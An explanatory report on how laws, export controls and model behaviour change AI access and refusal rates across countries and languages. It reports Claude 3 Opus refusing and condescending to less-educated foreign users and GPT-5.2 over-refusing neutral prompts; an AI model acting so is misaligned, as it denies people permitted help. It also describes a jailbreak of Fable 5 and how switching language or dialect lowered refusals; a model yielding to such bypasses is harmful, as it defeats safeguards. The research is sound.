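Supporters of the Chinese rules can point to their user protections, which require providers to safeguard personal data, label AI-generated content, work to prevent discrimination and handle complaints. Critics can object that the same rules make providers enforce political limits, and that a phrase like "harms the country's image" is too vague for a provider to know where the limit lies. A cautious company will therefore refuse more than the law requires. A government could require labels and privacy protection without banning criticism of its political system.

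Article 20 of the rules also covers foreign providers. It lets the regulator have a service from abroad blocked by technical means if it breaks Chinese law, a power the Garante lacked against DeepSeek. *Deepseek-Verbot* (2026), an article by the German consultancy ctsd, notes that Beijing blocks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly all other Western AI services. American providers also exclude mainland China, but if OpenAI lifted its exclusion, people there would still need Beijing's permission to use ChatGPT.

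### Functions that reach the European Union late

EU users sometimes get a product or function months after users elsewhere, even though no authority has banned it. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June the Irish data-protection authority said that Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week but had not given the authority a data-protection assessment. Google postponed the launch and opened Bard in the EU on July 13, after talks with regulators.

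In June 2024, Apple cited the Digital Markets Act as its reason for not releasing Apple Intelligence in the EU that year. Apple Intelligence is a set of writing, image and assistant functions that run partly on Apple's servers. The Act obliges the largest technology companies to make some of their products work with those of competitors, and Apple argued that this could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. The functions reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

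Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, disagreed, calling Apple's announcement a "stunning" admission that the new functions were another way of disabling competition. It is hard to know from outside who was right. The Commission had not ordered Apple to hold anything back, and a company that dislikes a law has an interest in showing customers what they lose because of it. But legal uncertainty is a real financial risk when fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

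The law is also meant to let smaller companies compete on the big platforms, an aim that has little to do with privacy or speech. Its supporters accept some delays in exchange. Critics reply that these delays hurt European users and businesses, including businesses that would have used the missing function to compete.

These delays can mislead someone comparing countries. A security team in Milan may lack a function that colleagues in Boston have used for months. If the Milan team's assistant can't open a file or remember an earlier conversation, it may give a worse answer or none, even though the underlying model is no more likely to refuse.

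### Grok and images that are illegal in some countries

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account on the network would stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users. X also said that where generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing was illegal, it would geoblock the function, meaning switch it off for users in those places.

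The second measure openly bases refusals on the user's country. Two people using the same model, language and type of account can send Grok the same request and get different results because one of them is in a country that bans the image.

Geoblocking doesn't fully protect the people shown in these images, because the block depends on where the user is. A man in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman in London, where the law forbids it, and send it to people there. A user in London could also use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere. The rule for all users avoids both problems, but it covered only some of the ways to make such images.

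Laws against sexualised images made without the subject's consent protect an identifiable victim, and users can express any political view without making such images. Elon Musk, who owns X, accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, but that charge would be stronger if the law had targeted opinions. A broad ban could still catch legitimate speech, such as satirical images of politicians.

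After complaints about deepfakes, Italy's data-protection authority formally warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app for creating fake nudes (Garante Privacy, 2026). It told them that they may be breaking the law themselves by making such images, but the warning doesn't change what the models will produce.

### How the providers' global policies deal with local law

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed position on adapting its models to different countries. When it launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that how far it would customise ChatGPT for governments was a big open question. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) answered part of that question in February 2026. The company was then testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that included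 the local curriculum.

OpenAI allows localisation to change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also sets limits that apply in every country. A government can't get a version that helps with persecution or mass surveillance, manipulates people, or undermines their participation in civic life.

ChatGPT may omit information when the law requires it, but it must tell the user in the same response what type of information it omitted and why. For example, a country might ban the publication of opinion polls in the last days before an election. If a user there asked who was ahead, ChatGPT could omit the latest figures, but it would have to say that it had left out polling data because of electoral law. It would also have to identify anything it had added.

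This promise is useful because readers who can see that something was left out can look for it elsewhere, whereas a rewritten answer might mislead them without their noticing. But OpenAI made the promise for services that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't clearly extend to apps that other companies build on the API. OpenAI also didn't explain what it would do if a government banned the notice as well as the information, which would force it to break the law, break its promise or leave the country.

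The promise also covers only omissions that a law requires. When ChatGPT refuses to write an exploit, the reason is normally OpenAI's own safety rules, so a defender is unlikely to see a notice citing national law.

Google and Anthropic deal with local law more briefly in their usage policies, chiefly by forbidding customers to use their models for illegal activity, which leaves customers to find out what is illegal. Germany's criminal code, for example, punishes people who make or pass on programs designed for committing computer crimes. German security testers have worried about that provision since 2007, although the Constitutional Court held in 2009 that it doesn't cover ordinary dual-use tools. The same rule can therefore forbid different things in different countries, even if the provider's filters treat every request alike.

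### Government bans on foreign models

Some governments leave a foreign model available to the public but ban it from their own offices. Several South Korean ministries and the police blocked DeepSeek in February 2025. Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a direction on DeepSeek's products to government bodies the same month. In March, 21 US states urged Congress to ban the software from all government devices.

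On October 19, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools and any other company's software built on its technology, according to *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* (Kitson, 2026). *US Bans DeepSeek AI From Civilian Government Systems Over Security Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) described the order as covering most civilian federal systems. The order doesn't stop private citizens or companies from using DeepSeek.

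The department's reasons included data protection and the risk of malware (Woollacott, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). The data argument is strong for DeepSeek's hosted service, which stores users' data in China, but much weaker for an open-weight copy on an agency's own servers, which needn't send anything to DeepSeek. The remaining worry with such a copy is that the model might have harmful behaviors its users haven't discovered, such as writing insecure code in certain situations.

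China's foreign ministry accused Washington of politicising technology and demanded that it withdraw the ban. The consultancy ctsd found this protest hard to take seriously because China blocks nearly all Western AI services, but it also noted that nobody had named a specific security flaw or incident as the trigger. A government doesn't need to wait for an attack to decide which software may handle its records, but without a published technical finding, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision rests on evidence about DeepSeek and how much on distrust of China.

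A ban that also covered private companies would involve industrial policy, because it would create demand for American models. Congress could, for example, bar operators of power stations and other sensitive infrastructure from using Chinese open-weight models. Supporters could argue for acting early, since companies will find it harder to give up a model they already depend on.

But such a ban would make work harder for some defenders. If it took effect before American open-weight models of similar quality existed, a power company's security team would have to use a weaker open-weight model, or rely more on hosted models and accept their refusals.

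## What happened when the United States barred foreign nationals from two models?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreign nationals from two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Italy and South Korea, by contrast, restricted foreign chatbots to protect people at home. The US controls lasted 18 days, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. In the same weeks OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request. The table shows who could use each model.

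| Period in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | All users in supported countries | A few Project Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US organisations | Customers cleared with the government |
| From July 1 | All users in supported countries | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others | General release on July 9 |

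### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, after giving the government a preview, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

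Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all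 customers the same night. Its other, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

A passport check would not have been enough to comply, because US export rules count companies incorporated abroad, but not lawful permanent residents, as foreign persons.

At a hypothetical Boston hospital, an American security analyst and an Indian colleague with permanent residence could have kept using Fable 5 without a licence. A German colleague on a temporary work visa would have needed one. So would a second American who was working from Portugal that week, because the letter also covered any destination abroad. To keep the model running for the first two, Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship, immigration status and current location.

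The hospital would have had its own problem if its software passed requests to Fable automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace such connections, since a foreign employee might reach a controlled model through an internal tool without logging in to Claude.

### The legal tool

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

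The government did not publish this letter, so the first legal analyses relied on inference. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* was right about the type of letter, but suggested that Commerce was using its power over exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and the letter cited different powers.

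The law firm Mayer Brown set out the two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

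Commerce used a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, so the rule also applied to a hospital in Canada. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those intelligence services, but the firm knew of no precedent for requiring licences so broadly on these grounds.

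Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why the ban was so broad, so any explanation is a guess. One possible reason is that a foreign agency could have evaded a ban on a few countries by using a VPN, a reseller or a front company in an allied country, as excluded customers already did. That would be a reason to extend the ban beyond China and Russia, but a weak one for including permanent staff of allied governments or Anthropic's own engineers.

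The order also seemed inconsistent with the same department's decision on the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule capped chip exports by country and put export controls on some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the rule did not control ordinary use.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which it had never enforced and which it claimed "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later Commerce required a licence before a foreign national could even send Fable 5 a question. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, pointed out that the administration wanted to export advanced AI chips to China yet was barring Britain from the best American models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*,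 quotes Ball calling the order "cartoonish".

In the government's defence, a letter about two models is much narrower than a permanent worldwide system, and Lutnick could withdraw it as quickly as he had sent it. However, the diffusion rule was public, so companies could plan for it and object to it before it applied to them.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce could require a licence only if letting someone use Fable 5 counted as exporting it. For users inside the United States, Commerce relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technical plans to a visiting colleague from Brazil, the law can treat this as sending the plans to Brazil. But the colleague has to receive the plans or learn what they contain. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

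BIS had long held that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. It published opinions to this effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

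Commerce could answer that foreign users can extract some of the technology through distillation, as Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review disputes this argument by comparing distillation with the reverse engineering of ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but export rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports.

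Another argument, made by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some of a model's answers could count as technology under the regulations, which define it as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Those items can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the question of whether anything is transferred, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only dangerous answers, and most people use Fable for other things. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

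A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis but almost no effect on customers. It would have applied to foreign employees at Anthropic who worked directly with the weights, possibly including people the company needed to fix the safeguards.

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. According to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), the case ended after Anthropic restored international access. Commerce could therefore try the same argument on another model. Mayer Brown warned that Commerce's reasoning could extend to any cloud product that finds software flaws.

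### What did the Amazon researchers show?

Neither side disputes the rough outline of the Amazon report. The researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

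Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It tested other models on the reported flaws and found that many could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it listed could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well below Fable in ability. On June 12 the company had described the flaws it had seen as minor and previously known.

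If these tests are right, the order could not keep the demonstrated abilities from anyone. A hacker in China could have got the same results from Kimi, a Chinese model outside Commerce's control. An outside security researcher who read the findings thought they were unremarkable, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes her as calling the prompts "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

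The government can fairly object that researchers demonstrate a bypass on harmless examples, while the risk depends on what else the same method might unlock. Fable 5 has the full abilities of Mythos behind its filters and Haiku does not, so testing Haiku on the published examples can't show what else the method might unlock in Fable 5. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that thousands of hours of attempts had produced no broad jailbreak, and that the Amazon method stayed within routine defensive work. But Anthropic had a product to sell, and outsiders cannot check the Amazon report.

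The government has published even less. In July, members of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. BIS had not sent the order to other departments for review, and Kessler maintained that the law didn't require it.

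This explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June 30 statement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its mind after more testing, or Commerce may have judged that even very strong safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable.

Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order.

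Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. Christakis wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate reaction to one, but rejected the idea that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe.

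Two weeks later, the administration also restrained Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, whose model had similar abilities. This is some evidence that punishing Anthropic was not the whole explanation. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties attached. The administration says this was because Anthropic had already turned down a request. A personal grudge and a real security concern could both have played a part.

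### The return of Mythos, then Fable

On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to the model. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

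The approved customers, which Anthropic described as US organisations, included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Access now depended on a person's employer, rather than mainly on nationality and location as it had under the June 12 order. A Spanish engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos again, but an American security team at a power company in Spain could not unless its employer was on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

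The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This fits Commerce's stated concern that the models might reach the wrong people, because a list of companies is easier to check than the users of a public app. Fable's protection depended on the filter that the Amazon researchers had got past.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method. Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring Mythos for its other partners in the United States and abroad. Security teams in allied countries that had relied on Mythos therefore had to wait longer than approved American teams.

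In the June 26 letter Lutnick credited "significant progress" and a promise from Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic published its side of the arrangement. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to:

- give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during testing
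- report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the repairs for independent testing
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented these as commitments, many of them building on earlier cooperation, and it's unclear which the government insisted on. The timing also fits the official's remark about strengthening government systems. A June 2 executive order had given several departments 30 days, until July 2, to start urgent work on their cyber defences. In the parts of his letters that the press quoted, Lutnick credits Anthropic's safeguards and doesn't mention the deadline.

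The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

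Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first two criteria, because other models could match its results and the bypass was narrow. It might score higher for effort, because Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to review code and fix its flaws. If a government and a company agreed on all four scores, they would be arguing about the same facts, though they could still disagree about whether the scores justify withdrawing a model.

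### The June 2 executive order and GPT-5.6

The government already had a plan for dealing with powerful models when it wrote to Anthropic. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. Under the arrangement, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.

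If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help defenders get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order's examples of defenders were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

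While the agencies were still designing the arrangement, OpenAI became the first company to delay a release. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. A person familiar with the matter said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

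OpenAI opened the limited preview on June 26, the day Mythos came back. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback. The government had approved the first customers. OpenAI called the step voluntary and short-term, and said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

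CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had approved the release, and GPT-5.6 became generally available two days later, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official said the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing.

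The official was right that no known law required OpenAI to ask, but the order's text is weaker than the official suggested. One clause says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but that clause does not forbid one. Another preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce had used such powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

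Kessler was more direct at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI may well have agreed for its own reasons, and it had been talking to officials about GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic order. But after June 12, any company that refused such a request knew BIS could restrict its models.

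Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Formal licensing causes delay and can favour large companies able to afford the paperwork, but it normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. OpenAI's customers had neither during the preview, and a foreign company left off the list could not find out whether its country was the reason.

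### New rules and later releases

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline in early August, but the White House chose not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials had let company representatives read the final text at a meeting but not scan or photograph it. The framework contains no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that a model causes before the model is released.

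People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models but not open-weight ones. During the government's 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The sources could not tell whether a foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner with early access, which left allies outside the process and their defenders uncertain.

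The framework leaves out open-weight models, which limits what it can achieve, but its rules would be hard to enforce on them because a large share of the strongest ones come from China.

Later launches went more smoothly. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI released it on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. By September 8, the model was also generally available through Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

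Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to all users in supported countries on November 9 and kept Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Neither company announced a schedule that put some countries ahead of others. Within supported countries, differences in who gets access, and when, now come mainly from vetting.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile written new export rules for computing power. An interim rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

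Like Anthropic's own ownership rule, this test depends on who owns the customer, but it restricts access to chips rather than to hosted models. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore may find it harder to rent the chips it needs to train a model, but whether its security team can use Claude or GPT still depends on the provider's policy.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced its end. This time Commerce published its reasons and invited comments for 60 days. The BIS summary of the changes included no general licence requirement for using a hosted model, and providers still have no published standard for when Commerce might impose one.

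## Does the same model refuse more for users of some countries or languages?

Export controls and ownership rules decide who can use a model. Among people who have access, the language of a request can change how often the model refuses, sometimes by a lot. In most tests, models refused English requests more often than requests in other languages. Mentioning a nationality or background in the prompt has had smaller effects, which vary by model. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the country of a user's account affects how often current models refuse.

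### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the same model gets the same request, and only one thing about the user changes. People who compare results online rarely do this. Suppose a security tester in Nairobi writes in Swahili on a free account and gets an answer, while a colleague in London writes in English on a company account and gets a refusal. Country, language and account type all differ, so they can't tell which one mattered.

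The table shows four things about a user that a test could change.

| What changes | How to change it alone | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | Use one account from machines in two countries | A VPN may itself affect the result |
| Account country | Use accounts from two countries in the same place | The accounts may differ in age, plan or standing |
| Language | Translate the request and keep everything else | The translation may be milder or contain errors |
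| Stated nationality | Add "I am Kenyan" or "I am British" to the prompt | The model may react to having a personal detail at all |

Some studies instead change the country a request is about, or tell the model to play a person from a certain country. Neither method gives direct evidence of how the model treats users from that country.

A language effect depends on the language of the request, not the user's country. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, it will do so for both Kenyan and British users.

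The test also has to be large, because models can answer the same prompt differently and most refusal rates are low. If a model refused 3% of requests from one country and 5% from another, a tester would need about 1,500 requests from each to have a good chance of showing that the gap wasn't due to chance.

Automatic counts of refusals can make a model look more permissive in a language than it is. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that models often refused indirectly in Farsi. They started with an explanation or suggested a legal alternative, and sometimes never wrote a sentence like "I cannot do that". The AI model that sorted the answers missed refusals unless they came at the very beginning.

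### The same request in different languages

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) is the clearest recent comparison between languages. The researchers wrote 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] tends to...", and translated them into Swahili with Google Translate. They then asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete both versions. To reduce random variation, they set the models to always choose the most likely next word.

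GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused nothing in either language. Race or ethnicity was the subject of 104 of GPT-5.2's refusals. It refused 17.8% of the English sentences about a "Black person", 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". The sentences were neutral, so these were over-refusals.

Swahili speakers got more answers, but the answers weren't necessarily better. GPT-5.2 stereotyped racial and ethnic groups in 51.2% of its Swahili completions, compared with 39.2% of its English ones.

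The main weakness of this comparison is the translation. Native speakers who checked the Swahili prompts found clumsy phrases and errors, including an invented word for "Sikh". GPT-5.2 would probably be less likely to refuse a prompt if it didn't recognise the group mentioned. Such errors could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, since none of the 4,900 Swahili prompts led to a refusal.

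In a second test, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful texts without the hate, a task where refusing leaves the hate in place. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* reports refusal rates of about 3% to 32% for English texts, depending on the model and the collection of texts. These figures are higher than a count of outright refusals would be, because they include answers that completed the rewrite but added a moral lecture.

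They then gave five models hateful texts in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. The models refused less often in most of these languages than in English, with large exceptions. Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Each language had its own set of texts, so part of the difference may come from the texts rather than the language.

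Translating one English collection into Chinese came closer to isolating the effect of language. GPT-4o mini refused 11.78% of the texts in English, but only 1.09% when it received them in Chinese and a translation program turned its answers back into English. The translation may have softened some insults. Im and colleagues also suspect that refusal rates in Chinese are low partly because the model fails to notice offensive content, in which case it might also miss requests that it ought to refuse.

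The largest gap appeared in an older test of a whole product, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues wrote 100 questions about the 2024 European and US elections, translated them into nine other languages and asked each one twice, using a Dutch network address wherever they could.

Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election when they were asked in English, but only 23% in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. The rate for Dutch was 28%. A voter in Amsterdam could therefore have avoided most of the blocks by switching from English to Dutch, without changing location.

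Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues retested four of the languages. The English rate had fallen from 90% to 30%, and the other three were also at roughly 30%. Microsoft had not explained the change. A measured difference between languages can evidently disappear within months, so even careful results need to be reported with the date of testing.

Language doesn't always matter this much. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about political figures and found that several models refused at similar rates in every language tested. Gemini also showed no gap between English and Swahili, with zero refusals in both.

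### A nationality or background in the prompt

The best-known study of how models treat foreign users is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). It put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, 1,000 about science and 817 about common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin, but all the questions were in English.

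Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when a biography described the user as foreign, with little education and weak English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. For the same users, GPT-4 refused 0.03% of the questions and Llama 3 8B refused 1.83%, both slightly below their rates without a biography.

Claude also avoided subjects including nuclear power, weapons and women's health with less educated users from Iran or Russia. In one refusal, it told the user that the question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village". It had answered the same kinds of questions for other people, so it wasn't refusing for lack of knowledge.

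Country alone mattered much less, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues found far smaller differences in answer quality for foreign users with more formal education. They acknowledged that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. An engineer in Tehran who writes an ordinary work request gives the model far fewer cues than those biographies did.

There seems to be no exact repeat of this experiment on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, by asking them to complete 2,219 sentence fragments about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts introduced the user as a white, Black or Singaporean man working as a sales executive.

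Qwen didn't refuse any requests. Gemma was 1.8 percentage points less likely to refuse a man who called himself Singaporean than one who called himself white, and 7.5 points more likely to refuse one who called himself Black. On this evidence, being foreign didn't lead to more refusals.

Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. A model that gets half a sentence may ask for the rest out of confusion rather than caution, but confusion alone wouldn't explain why Gemma did it more often with Black users.

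Their counts also show that Gemma evaded more often when a prompt included any biography, about 22% of the time compared with about 3% without one. Comparing "I am Singaporean" with no introduction would therefore have shown a large increase in refusals and led testers to wrongly attribute it to nationality.

Haq and Saldías also wrote the instruction in two dialects, without a biography of the user. Standard English without a biography had led to 95 evasions. Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, led to 16, and African American Vernacular English led to 116. They call the result a "dialect jailbreak" because refusals nearly vanished, but that description fits only Singlish.

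Newer hosted models react to some personal details too. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models survey questions on ten political topics, along with user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, but not nationality. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the questions when the user was described as conservative and 16.2% when the user was described as liberal.

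GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% overall, and none of the five traits produced a gap of five percentage points or more. This suggests that not every current model has a large education effect like the one in Claude 3 Opus. But because GPT-6 Luna refused so rarely, it could refuse one group twice as often as another without producing a five-point gap.

### When the model plays a foreigner

Several studies assigned a nationality to the model instead of the user. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told four models to adopt the identity of a person from one of 110 countries and name the emotion that person would feel in each of 7,665 situations. The study used three versions of the instructions and about 506,000 prompts for each of five world regions.

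Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, refused 5.98% of the prompts for Asian and Pacific countries and between 3.34% and 3.82% for the other regions. North Korea was among the countries with the most refusals. When Llama was asked to play a North Korean, it sometimes refused to name an emotion for getting on a crowded bus.

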